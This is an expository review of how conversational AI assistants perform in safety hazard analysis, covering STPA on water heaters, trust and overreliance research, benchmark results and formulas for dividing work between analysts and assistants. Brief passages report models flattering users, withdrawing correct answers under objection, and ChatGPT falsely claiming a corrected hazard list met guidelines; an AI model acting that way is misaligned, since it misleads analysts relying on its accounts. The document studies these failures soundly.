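# Working with a conversational AI assistant in safety analysis: judgement, trust and the division of work

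## What safety analysts do, and what it means to trust an assistant

Safety analysts work out, before a system goes into service, how it could injure people or destroy something they value. Industrial standards for cars, railways and aircraft require this work, which is usually called hazard analysis. Analysts draw on design documents, records of earlier accidents and a good deal of imagination. Some now also converse with a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that writes replies to typed questions. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) is an early proposal for working this way. In their scheme, the model is an assistant to the analyst, who describes the system, asks whether particular conditions could lead to harm, and decides what to do with the replies.

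A safety analysis produces a set of linked lists. The first contains losses: deaths, injuries, damage, or anything else that the people with a stake in the system cannot accept. The next covers hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material. Whether anyone dies depends partly on the wind, which the engineers do not control, so the hazard is the release. Further lists set out how each hazard could come about and what the design must do to prevent it.

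### No complete list to check against

A reviewer can check whether any entry in such an analysis is true, but Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that nobody can verify before deployment that the analysis is complete. New kinds of failure become known through incidents, often years after the design decisions, and companies tend to keep their incident records closed. Comparing the analysis with a second one cannot establish completeness either. Siddique writes that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system. He offers this as an illustration, not an experimental result, but real fault trees support the concern about missing entries.

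A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, and an example in the original study starts from the rupture of a hot water tank. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, found omissions in later trees. One, for an aircraft collision avoidance system, left out the possibility that the air traffic controller does not notice a warning. Another included controllers checking a difference in speed incorrectly, but not failing to check it at all. Both omissions are obvious once mentioned. The method has no rule for when to stop, and Thomas observes that in practice analysts often stop where the causes are no longer obvious or become too complex.

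### A water heater in five steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe control as well as broken parts. Leveson and Thomas illustrate why with the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, the landing sensors gave false signals, and the software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. No component had failed. Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps and derive the safety requirements from the last, and Thomas (2025) still teaches it that way in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) divide the same work into five steps in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*.

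Diemert and Weber used a system small enough to follow by hand: a controller, a heater, a water tank and a thermometer.

**Step 1** defines losses and hazards. The loss here is injury to people. The hazard, H-1, is water flowing out of the tank at more than 90 °C.

In **Step 2**, analysts model the control structure, which shows which element commands which and what information comes back. The controller sends an enable signal to the heater, which warms the tank while the signal lasts. The thermometer reports the temperature to the controller, which compares it with a setpoint, the temperature the water should have.

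In **Step 3**, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard because the controller gives them, fails to give them, mistimes them, or applies them for too long or too short a time. The analyst checks each command for each of these possibilities.

| Type | The enable signal | Can it lead to H-1? |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller withholds the signal while the water is cold | No, the water stays cold |
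| Given | The controller sends the signal while the water is already close to 90 °C | Yes |
| Too early or too late | The controller starts heating before the water has cooled enough to need it | Only if the water is already close to 90 °C, as in the row above |
| Too long or too short | The controller keeps sending the signal after the water has reached the setpoint | Yes, in some conditions |

The last row shows why the surroundings matter. In Diemert and Weber's description, water enters the tank at between 5 and 60 °C. Suppose the heater, left on continuously, warms the water by 35 degrees as it passes through. Water supplied at 5 °C then leaves at 40 °C and hurts nobody, but water supplied at 60 °C leaves at 95 °C. In STPA the analyst assumes the worst case, and so keeps the entry and writes it out with the five parts that Leveson and Thomas ask for: the source, the type, the control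 action, the context and the link to a hazard.

*UCA-1: The controller keeps sending the enable signal after the water in the tank has reached the setpoint [H-1].*

The context ("after the water in the tank has reached the setpoint") has to be the true state of the water, not the controller's reading of it, because a wrong reading is a cause, and causes belong to the next step. Inverting the entry gives the constraint that the controller must stop the enable signal once the water reaches the setpoint.

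In **Step 4**, the analyst works out how UCA-1 could happen, and how a correct command could fail to be carried out. Limescale on the thermometer could make it read low. Or the controller could stop the signal on time, but a sticking relay could keep the heater on. A third scenario can happen without any fault, because Diemert and Weber's thermometer measures the water inside the tank but reports that as the temperature of the water flowing out. Since hot water rises, if the outlet is at the top and the thermometer is lower down, the reading can be comfortable while the water at the tap is scalding.

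In **Step 5**, analysts turn the scenarios into safety requirements. For instance, the thermometer must measure at the outlet, and the heater must lose power at a fixed temperature whatever the controller commands.

In the first row of the table, withholding heat is harmless only because step 1 named a single hazard. *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, multiplies in lukewarm water, and an analyst who knows this would add a second hazard and fill in the first row. This kind of error is an omission, meaning that a hazard is missing from the analysis rather than false or badly stated. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but the contexts an analyst thinks of and the hazards listed at the start may still be incomplete. An assistant might have helped here, depending on its instructions. Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT that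 there were no more dangerous events. In earlier trials without that sentence, it had described others, such as the water freezing.

Two older methods remain in wide use. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part and record how each part can fail, why, and with what effect. A worksheet that Thomas reproduces gives the example of a water tank that leaks because of corrosion and loses its water. Because every entry starts with the failure of one part, the method misses cases like the badly placed thermometer, where every part works.

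In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team examines possible deviations from a process's design one by one. IEC's international standard *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) covers the method. The team combines a guide word with a property of the process, such as "no" with "flow", and asks what could cause no flow and what would follow. The process-safety firm Primatech warns that teams are likely to miss scenarios if they pick these properties from a checklist without working out what the design should do.

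### Trust and reliance

All three methods guide where the analyst looks, but what the analyst notices there depends on experience, attention and knowledge of the system. An assistant can make suggestions at this stage. Researchers who study automation have long asked how much weight such suggestions should get.

Trust is the analyst's belief about how far they can depend on the assistant. Reliance is what they do with its output. In their research review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) class trust as an attitude based on beliefs, and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, and an analyst who calls the assistant unreliable may still paste its list into the report on the evening before a review. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build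 Human-Compatible AI*, likewise treat overreliance as a behaviour, and name saving time and reducing workload among its causes besides trust.

Asking people how they feel about a machine is a poor way to predict how they will use it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the machine's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect from their scores. The result comes from one condition, in which the machine's reliability stayed constant, so it does not show that complacent people generally make better monitors.

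Calibrated trust matches how reliable the assistant is on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well a person's trust reflects differences in the machine's performance. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the machine can do barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is whether a person trusts the machine for particular functions or moments, or as a whole. An analyst with specific trust might let the assistant tidy the wording of unsafe control actions but give no weight to its opinion on severity. An analyst who has one level of trust in "the AI" can't make that distinction, even if that level is right on average.

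Badly calibrated trust can result in misuse or disuse of automation, terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997) that the field still uses. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is neglect or underuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

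Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which can outnumber true ones even when an alarm is accurate, if the dangerous condition is rare. Suppose that the condition holds in one case in a thousand, and that an alarm sounds in 99% of the dangerous cases and in 1% of the safe ones. The people in the control room will then hear about ten false alarms for every true one.

### Two errors with different costs

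Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and to search less for contrary evidence. Analysts who accept advice too readily include false hazards in the analysis, and they miss real ones when they search too little.

Suppose the assistant warns that a thermometer reading too high will cause the water to overheat. This is wrong, because a high reading makes the controller stop heating early. If the analyst accepts the warning, engineers may spend a week adding a second sensor that does nothing to address H-1. The harm is limited, and because the claim is written down, anyone with the control diagram can correct it. Now suppose that neither the assistant nor the analyst thinks of *Legionella*. The analysis will then contain no requirement or test for it, and the reviewer will have no claim to correct. The omission may go unnoticed until a tenant gets sick.

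Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe overreliance in terms of the first kind of error, accepting something wrong. That emphasis is risky in a safety analysis, because the second kind, omission, usually has worse consequences and is much harder to count. The two can overlap. If an analyst asks whether a command could lead to a hazard and the assistant wrongly answers no, accepting that answer creates an omission. Large numbers of false hazards also do harm, because they take up time the analyst could have spent looking elsewhere and get people into the habit of skimming.

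### How a conversation differs from an alarm

An alarm is built to detect one condition, so its makers can test it on cases with and without that condition and publish both error rates. A risk score is a single number for a single question, and someone can later compare it with what happened. Much of the earlier research on overreliance concerned tasks like these, which have clear standards for a right answer.

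An assistant answers questions on any subject in the same fluent prose, whether or not it handles the subject well. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this versatility can make it seem competent at everything, and that a reply may be partly correct, which makes it hard to accept or reject as a whole. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) adds that a model produces so much new text so quickly that checking it becomes laborious, and that users mistake volume for accuracy.

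Unlike an alarm signal, which is the same for every listener, an assistant's reply depends on what the analyst has just typed. An analyst who writes that she suspects the thermometer will probably get a page about thermometers, and may mistake it for a second opinion when it largely repeats her own. Models often lean towards agreement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that some models validate users more often than human judges of the same situation do, and that users prefer and trust those models more. A model may even withdraw a correct answer when the user objects, so its agreement is weak evidence that the analyst is right.

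The hardest difference to deal with is that the assistant's answers are open-ended. If a tested smoke alarm stays silent, the owner can use its known miss rate to judge how far to rely on that silence. But a list of twelve causes of overheating looks the same whether or not there is a thirteenth. Conversation makes this worse because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves unsaid. A colleague who knew of a serious thirteenth cause would have mentioned it. There is no such basis for assuming that an assistant would have done so, and experiments are needed to find out how good its lists are.

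People who check the outputs of AI systems for safety face the same problem, for instance when they judge whether an agent's plan is dangerous or a model's answer is deceptive. Their checks also ultimately depend on human judgement. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that people working with AI help corrected fewer of the model's errors, even where their overall accuracy rose. The researchers could count those errors because every test item had a reference answer.

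## What assistants get right and wrong in hazard analysis

Since 2023, researchers have tested language models on hazard analysis in much the same way. They describe a system to the model, ask it for hazards, causes or ratings, and have people who know the method mark the replies. If they ask about one condition at a time, they can count the false answers but can't tell whether the model would have left any conditions out. To test for that, they have to ask for a whole list and compare it with a second one, which may also be incomplete.

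### The first tests

Diemert and Weber tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on the water heater from the previous section and two harder versions of it. Both harder versions had valves on the flow into and out of the tank, and the hardest also had a second feedback loop inside the plant. They asked ChatGPT 78 questions, each about whether one possible unsafe control action could lead to a hazard, such as water leaving the tank too hot. Both researchers were experienced in STPA, and they marked every word of every reply as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

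Of the 78 replies, 50 (64%) contained something useful and 46 (59%) contained an error, so at least 18 contained both.

| | Simplest heater | Middle heater | Most complex heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 6 | 28 | 44 |
| Replies with something useful | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Replies with an error | 3 | 14 | 29 |
| Share of words marked incorrect | 11% | 17% | 36% |

The share of incorrect words more than tripled from the simplest heater to the most complex, and even that one is far simpler than a car or a chemical plant.

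One question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could make the outgoing water too hot. ChatGPT correctly answered no but gave a false reason. It wrote that the valve controls how fast water enters the tank and has no effect on the temperature of the water leaving it, when in fact the incoming water cools the tank.

The false reason could lead an analyst to skip the next question and miss a real unsafe control action. Suppose the heater stays on and, as in the earlier example, adds 35 degrees, so that water entering at 25 °C leaves at 60 °C. If the valve lets in half as much water, each litre spends twice as long in the tank, gains 70 degrees and leaves at 95 °C. An analyst who had accepted that the valve does not affect temperature would see no reason to ask what happens when the controller opens it too late or only partly.

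Diemert and Weber thought their figures might understate the value of the exercise, because reading ChatGPT's explanations, even wrong ones, made them think of things that weren't in the replies. This is the impression of two experts, who did not measure the effect. They also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to use "no" and "unlikely" interchangeably, so an analyst should not read "unlikely" as an estimate of probability.

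Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas tried ChatGPT with GPT-4 on STPA in 2024, giving it one control action per prompt. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of its output was correct.

In the same year, Thomas (2024) tried a more open request in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*. He uploaded the STPA handbook and asked ChatGPT for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. It listed items such as a malfunction of the thermal control system, which is a fault in one component, whereas a hazard in STPA is a state of the whole satellite. When Thomas asked for a correction, ChatGPT proposed a failure of the onboard processing unit, also a component fault, and said the new list followed the guidelines.

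After two hours of coaching over 22 prompts, ChatGPT had produced two acceptable hazards, each one sentence long. It therefore missed at least one of the three that human practitioners had listed: the satellite exposes people or sensitive equipment to harmful emissions, enters an unstable or unrecoverable orbit, or cannot collect or return its mission data.

Thomas estimates that a motivated newcomer needs 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part of the method and another 10 to 20 to carry it out. He bases these figures on his teaching experience and did not time a newcomer on the same satellite. He also did not try to optimise his prompts, and better ones might have saved some of the two hours. He observes that most of the wrong hazards would look reasonable to someone without training in STPA, and that the managers of an untrained team could easily believe the assistant had done the job.

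### How later studies arrived at high marks

Some results from 2025 look much better. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, reports complete agreement between ChatGPT and a reference analysis for four machines: a motorised gate, a weaving machine, a driverless transport vehicle and a rotary printing press. Iyenghar used the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4 Turbo, and machine safety experts reviewed its replies.

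The main task was to rate risk. Machine safety engineers give each safety function a required performance level, from *a* for the lowest risk to *e* for the highest. The level depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. Iyenghar took the correct levels from a published set of worked examples.

The procedure guaranteed the agreement, because the experts kept comparing ChatGPT's ratings with the published ones and giving it feedback until the two matched. The prompts also revealed the main hazards. For the gate, Iyenghar told ChatGPT to focus on crushing and shearing, the two hazards in the reference, and the prompt for the printing press described all three of its safety functions. The title's reference to Clever Hans fits the experiment better than the headline result does, because the horse seemed to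 do arithmetic but was reading the body language of a questioner who knew the answer.

Before correction, ChatGPT rated crushing by the gate at *d* when the reference level was *c*, which would have led to an unnecessarily strict design. Its first ratings for the transport vehicle and the printing press were right. The experts then asked it to reassess the risks with additional protective measures in place, and it wrongly lowered two ratings from *d* to *c*, for collisions between the vehicle and workers and for the function that limits the press's speed while its guard door is open. The follow-up question therefore introduced both of the dangerous errors. Iyenghar concludes that experts should send further prompts of this kind only when necessary.

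Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a picture of the control structure of an aircraft's wheel brakes and lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios (accounts of how a hazard could come about). Annotators familiar with STPA marked 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions as correct and useful, 6 as correct but useless and 5 as incorrect. They marked 49 of the 50 scenarios as correct and useful.

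The second figure is hard to accept. The prompt's list of hazards came from a chapter of the STPA handbook that also uses examples from other systems, including a satellite, a drone and a nuclear plant. GPT-4o tied 22 of its 50 scenarios to hazards from these other systems. In one, a satellite communication error prevents the collection of scientific data, which has nothing to do with aircraft brakes. The researchers had defined a scenario as incorrect if it did not pertain to the system or its environment, yet the annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful. Excluding them leaves 27 useful scenarios, or 54% of the total.

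The brake system also comes from a public textbook, which GPT-4o may have seen in training. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found most of the output new compared with the examples in their prompts. The problem is common, and *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, recommends testing on unpublished or newly built cases to avoid it.

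### Subject knowledge without the method

A model may give plenty of accurate detail about a machine and still analyse it badly. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, on STPA and on the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in the work of people and machines can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and followed the requested format more closely. But neither model treated the system as a whole or followed up on its own earlier outputs. The second weakness is serious in STPA, where every unsafe control action must trace back to a hazard identified in the first step.

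In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two nuclear power plant accidents in which a steam generator tube ruptures, and then to carry out a human reliability analysis, which examines how operators might fail to do what an accident requires of them. They gave the model no plant documents. Two specialists in IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed the analysis.

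The accidents Claude described were technically coherent. It gave realistic instrument readings for a stuck valve and sensible time limits for the operators, although some of its pressure settings may have come from different plant designs. But it left out the description of events, the timeline and the task analysis that the method requires before anyone looks for failures. It also borrowed terms from other methods and named the "dominant" failure modes before anyone had calculated a probability.

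The reviewers objected that Claude's list of human failures split some actions that analysts normally treat together, and that the preparatory steps were missing. They did not consider the list false, and someone checking the entries one at a time could have approved most of them. But the preparatory steps are meant to identify tasks that might go wrong, and a reviewer who sees only the finished list will not know which tasks Claude never considered.

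### Results published in 2026

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini) the same drawing of pipes and instruments and asked each to fill in complete HAZOP worksheets. The models were already old when the article appeared. All four scored above 86% on F1, which here measures how similar their worksheets were to one that experts had prepared, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

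The two results are compatible. HAZOP worksheets share a layout and vocabulary, so a model's worksheet can resemble an expert's in both and still describe events that could not happen in the plant. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the top of the validity range, reviewers would accept only about 13 of these. The safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedures for people to follow, with little variety in other ways of reducing the risk.

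The largest test so far uses newer models and cases from industry. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases that certified engineers had analysed in workshops under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars. Every case concerns the same malfunction, unrequested drive force, but the road, weather, speeds and nearby traffic vary. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, analysed 1,000 of the cases, with three worked examples as a guide each time.

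In one task, the models described the hazardous event, its consequence and the people at risk. A tenth model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored their descriptions against the engineers', and on a sample of 180 outputs its scores closely followed those of certified engineers. On a scale from 0 to 1, most models scored above 0.9 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.200 for the chain of causes and its fit to the scenario. Wu and colleagues conclude that models often write plausible accounts of hazards. That may be right, but the low score matters more to an analyst who needs the account to match a particular road.

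In one published example, a car travels at 40 km/h on an urban road, 33 metres behind a slower vehicle. The engineers wrote that the car suddenly accelerates on a downhill road and hits the vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that it accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. This leaves out the slope and the distance, which both affect whether the driver can prevent the crash. But the scenario as printed does not mention a slope either, so some of the low marks may reflect facts that only the engineers had.

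The other task was rating under ISO 26262, in which engineers judge how often a situation arises (exposure), how badly it could hurt someone (severity) and how well the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability). A fixed table converts the three judgements into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Cases below A are labelled QM (quality management), meaning that ordinary quality procedures are enough.

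The models did badly here. Wu and colleagues scored them with macro-F1, which gives rare levels the same weight as common ones, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the most common one. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.261 out of a possible 1. For comparison, the researchers wrote a few fixed rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. These rules scored 0.171 on the final level, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, and they beat 13 of the 18 on controllability.

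Asking a model to explain its reasoning before answering made the most dangerous error more common in this test. Across the nine models, the share of cases at levels A to C labelled QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. At level C, the highest in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Overall accuracy can hide this increase. One of the Qwen models went from 24% to 53% accuracy with reasoning, probably because QM is a very common label and a model that chooses it more often will be right more often.

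Models also overrated hazards. In one case a car was slowing from 40 km/h as a pedestrian or cyclist crossed 33 metres ahead, about three seconds away at that speed. The engineers judged the situation easy to control and assigned level B. The model rated exposure and severity correctly but gave controllability its worst value, and this one mistake raised the level in the table to D.

Human ratings are not perfect either. The two engineers who reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. That figure probably overstates somewhat how reliably people rate cases, because the engineers were checking existing analyses, which is easier than rating a case from scratch. Wu and colleagues also told every model which malfunction to consider, so they did not test whether a model would have thought of it.

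### Judging proposals for AI safety research

People who work on the safety of AI systems have to make judgements they can't look up in a table, such as which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two research proposals. Since there was no answer key, they built one from the preferences of experienced researchers. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only judgements made with strong confidence, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

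That left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the answer key on 77% of them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test cannot reliably rank the models.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it, although a proposal can answer the question neatly and still be poor research.

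Baig and colleagues found Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol near chance at choosing between two proposals, although both models were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. They think future models could close the gap with human researchers. The filtering made the choices easier than those in ordinary work. Before discussion, and with no filter for confidence, the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was only 53%. A model's preference between two proposals is therefore weak evidence even where experienced people mostly agree, and nobody has shown that it is better where they disagree.

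### Which errors a reviewer can see

Gangopadhyay and colleagues found recurring faults in studies that relied mainly on prompts: missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, unstated assumptions and weak countermeasures. These faults and the errors described above fall into four groups that need different kinds of checking.

| Error | Example | What a reviewer needs in order to find it |
|---|---|---|
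| False statement | The inflow valve has no effect on the water's temperature (Diemert and Weber) | Knowledge of the system, and attention to the reasons as well as the answer |
| Generic or irrelevant item | A satellite communication error in an analysis of aircraft brakes (Raeisdanaei and colleagues) | The control diagram, to see whether the item refers to anything in it |
| Wrong severity rating | A collision with a worker lowered from *d* to *c* (Iyenghar) | A separate rating, made before seeing the assistant's |
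| Omission | One of the satellite's three hazards never appears (Thomas) | A source of hazards other than the assistant's list |

False statements are the easiest errors to find because they are on the page. The reviewer still needs the right knowledge to recognise them, and may skip the reasoning when the answer above it is correct.

Reviewers can also see generic items, but have little reason to object to them. For example, advice to monitor the water temperature applies to every water heater. Diemert and Weber marked such remarks as correct but not useful, and such text made up 38% of the words in ChatGPT's replies. In large numbers, generic items use up the reviewer's attention, as false hazards do.

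A reviewer can't easily spot a wrong rating, because a *c* looks as reasonable as a *d* until someone works through the severity, the exposure and the chance of escape again. Overrating a hazard wastes money, but underrating it can have the same effect as omitting it. If a model labels a level C hazard QM, the hazard stays on the list, but the safety requirements that should follow from it are missing.

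Reading an assistant's list carefully will not reveal what is missing from it. Researchers usually count omissions by comparing the list with an expert's, but this method can mark a correct answer wrong if the expert left it out. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to link hazards to losses, it linked a bystander's exposure to radiation with physical injury. The link is obviously right, but the scoring counted it as an error because the STPA handbook does not include it.

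Some faults don't appear in the text of an analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the software that connects an analyst to a model. The hazards it identifies include a request to the model that the software never logs, a system description that someone has tampered with, and two parts of an analysis attributed to different model versions without notice. A reviewer can look for these only in the software's records.

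Nearly all the numbers in this section measure the models' output. The experiments on the water heaters, aircraft brakes, nuclear accidents, HAZOP worksheets and cars, and the comparison of STPA with FRAM, scored what models wrote, and TASTE scored which proposals they chose. None measured what an analyst went on to find, believe or leave out after reading the output. If 78% of an assistant's suggestions are useful, they may add to the analyst's own list, but reading them may also lead the analyst to stop searching early, the kind of narrowing that Siddique calls the competence shadow.

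Thomas and Iyenghar came closer to real use, since people worked with ChatGPT over several rounds. But those people already had the correct answers, and neither study compared them with analysts doing the same work without the assistant. Qi and colleagues did compare ChatGPT's results with those of human experts, under several ways of sharing the work. They found that ChatGPT could be unreliable alone but might outperform the experts when people designed the collaboration carefully.

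## Deciding who does what, and in which order

Qi and colleagues gave ChatGPT three roles in the same analysis and compared each result with one that human experts had already published. They studied automatic emergency braking, which slows or stops a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted in time, and demand-side management, which adjusts how much electricity customers use so that the grid does not overload. Most of the comparison concerns the unsafe control actions for one command in each system. The experts had listed four for the brake command and six for a demand for extra grid capacity.

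### From a single question to a working exchange

In the one-off scheme, the researchers named the system and the method and left the whole analysis to ChatGPT. In the recurring one-way scheme, they asked for one step of STPA at a time but did not question the answers. In the recurring two-way scheme, experts reworked every answer and based the next question on their revised version.

| Scheme | Exchanges with ChatGPT | Experts' four braking entries found, by the researchers' count | Skill needed | Time |
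|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 1 | 2 | None | Low |
| Recurring one-way | 5 or 6 | 4 | A little | Medium |
| Recurring two-way | 5 or 6, each followed by expert work | 4 | A lot | High |

The one-off analysis had no entries for braking when there is no risk of a collision, or for braking too long or too briefly. Both recurring schemes also produced entries that the experts' analyses lacked. For the electricity system, these included conflicting commands from local and central controllers, and commands from someone with no authority to give them.

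The two perfect scores depend on generous matching. The one-way scheme's five braking entries cover braking that is late, too hard, too weak or unnecessary. They omit the first entry on the experts' list, in which the brake command never comes. In the two-way scheme, ChatGPT's draft included brakes that fail to release once the danger has passed, which is close to "braking too long". The experts dropped this entry from their revised list, which shows that an expert who edits an assistant's list can remove a real hazard as well as add one. Qi and colleagues instead counted an entry about incorrect braking force as covering duration.

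The experts also seem to have had access to the answers, since one of the ten entries in their revised list for the electricity system repeats an entry from the published analysis word for word. No comparable team spent the same extra hours without ChatGPT, so the study doesn't show how much the assistant contributed beyond what a second look would have found. It does give a good reason not to use the one-off scheme, which lost two of the four items on a list.

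Qi and colleagues also tested how specific the request should be. For each of 38 commands in the electricity system, they tried a plain question, a general prompt guide (a role, a task, steps and limits) and a template that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action. The template gave a share of correct entries 9 percentage points higher than the plain question, but 1.5 fewer correct entries per command than the general guide. A strict template therefore suits an analyst who is filling in a known table better than one who is looking for gaps.

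### How a draft narrows the search

Siddique theorises that it matters who goes first because an AI-written draft narrows the reviewer's search through four mechanisms. He assigns each mechanism a number between 0 and 1 for the share of the reviewer's ability that remains after its effect. His running example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home.

Scope framing comes from the categories in the draft. If the assistant has sorted the robot's hazards into mechanical failures and collisions, a reviewer can easily think of one more collision but will find it harder to think of a resident with dementia who does not understand the robot's warning signal. Siddique assumes that the reviewer could still think of 80% of the possible hazards.

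Attention allocation is how reviewers divide their time between checking a draft and searching for missing hazards. Checking is a limited task with visible progress, while searching has no clear end and may find nothing. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort and sets the share left for searching at 30%.

Confidence asymmetry can lead a reviewer to drop her own discoveries. Seeing a hazard she found in the draft as well reassures her, but if the draft lacks it, she may doubt herself and discard it. Siddique assumes that reviewers keep 70% of the hazards they find that are missing from the draft.

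The fourth mechanism is time compression. Managers see the assistant produce a draft in minutes and shorten the schedule, in his example from 40 hours to 24, a ratio of 0.6. The finished document does not show which hazards were missed because of the shorter schedule, so nothing discourages managers from shortening it again.

Siddique multiplies the numbers because each mechanism reduces the ability that remains after the others. Framing, attention and confidence together give 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168, and time compression reduces this to about 0.10. An analyst who would find 85% of the hazards when working alone then finds fewer than 9% of the ones the draft missed.

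### Four arrangements and their formulas

To compare ways of working, Siddique defines quality, *Q*, as the share of all safety-critical issues that the analysis includes. False hazards do not lower *Q*. In the formulas below, *h* is the share that one analyst finds alone with enough time, *a* is the share that the assistant finds alone, and *k* is the number of analysts. His example uses *h* = 0.85 and *a* = 0.65.

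**AI first.** The assistant writes a draft and the analysts review it. Siddique calls this serial dependency and regards it as the usual practice. With *s* for the 0.168 above and *t* for the time factor of 0.6:

Q = a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − s × t × h)ᵏ]

The assistant contributes its 65%. One reviewer then searches the remaining 35% with an ability of 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.086, which adds 3 percentage points. The total is 68%, well below the 85% that the analyst would have reached alone.

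**Independent analyses, merged.** The analysts and the assistant each work without seeing the others' results, and a lead analyst combines the lists. Siddique allows for blind spots that everyone shares. On a fraction *r* of the issues (0.3), all participants succeed or fail together, and they miss a share *b* of those (0.4):

Q = 1 − r × b − (1 − r) × (1 − h)ᵏ × (1 − a)

With three analysts, shared blind spots cost 12 points and everything else costs less than a tenth of a point, which leaves 88%.

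**AI for clerical work only.** Analysts do all the safety reasoning, and the assistant formats tables, fills in templates and checks cross-references. The danger is a boundary error, where a task that looked clerical turns out to affect the content. If such errors occur with probability *e* (0.03) and affect a fraction *d* of the issues (0.5):

Q = h × (1 − e × d)

This gives 84%. Siddique expects the arrangement to save 30% of the time spent on auxiliary work.

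**Human first, AI second.** The analyst completes an analysis, then shows it to the assistant and asks what is missing. Here *c* is the share of the assistant's valid suggestions that the analyst accepts (0.7), and *v* is how far the analyst's list holds back the assistant's own search (0.3):

Q = h + (1 − h) × c × (1 − v) × a

The analyst keeps her 85%, and the assistant recovers about a third of the remaining 15%, for a total of 90%.

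### What the model supports

Siddique acknowledges that none of these inputs comes from measurements of safety engineers at work. He calls his values illustrative and asks for experiments to replace them. He also argues that his qualitative conclusions hold over a wide range of values, which is partly right for the AI-first result. The 0.3 for attention matters most, lowering the figure from 89% to 72%. Using it means assuming that a reviewer with 30% of the time finds 30% as much, but reviewers usually find the most in the first hours of a search. If we instead assume that they find the same share of the remaining hazards each hour, and apply that to both attention and time, the AI-first result rises only to 71%.

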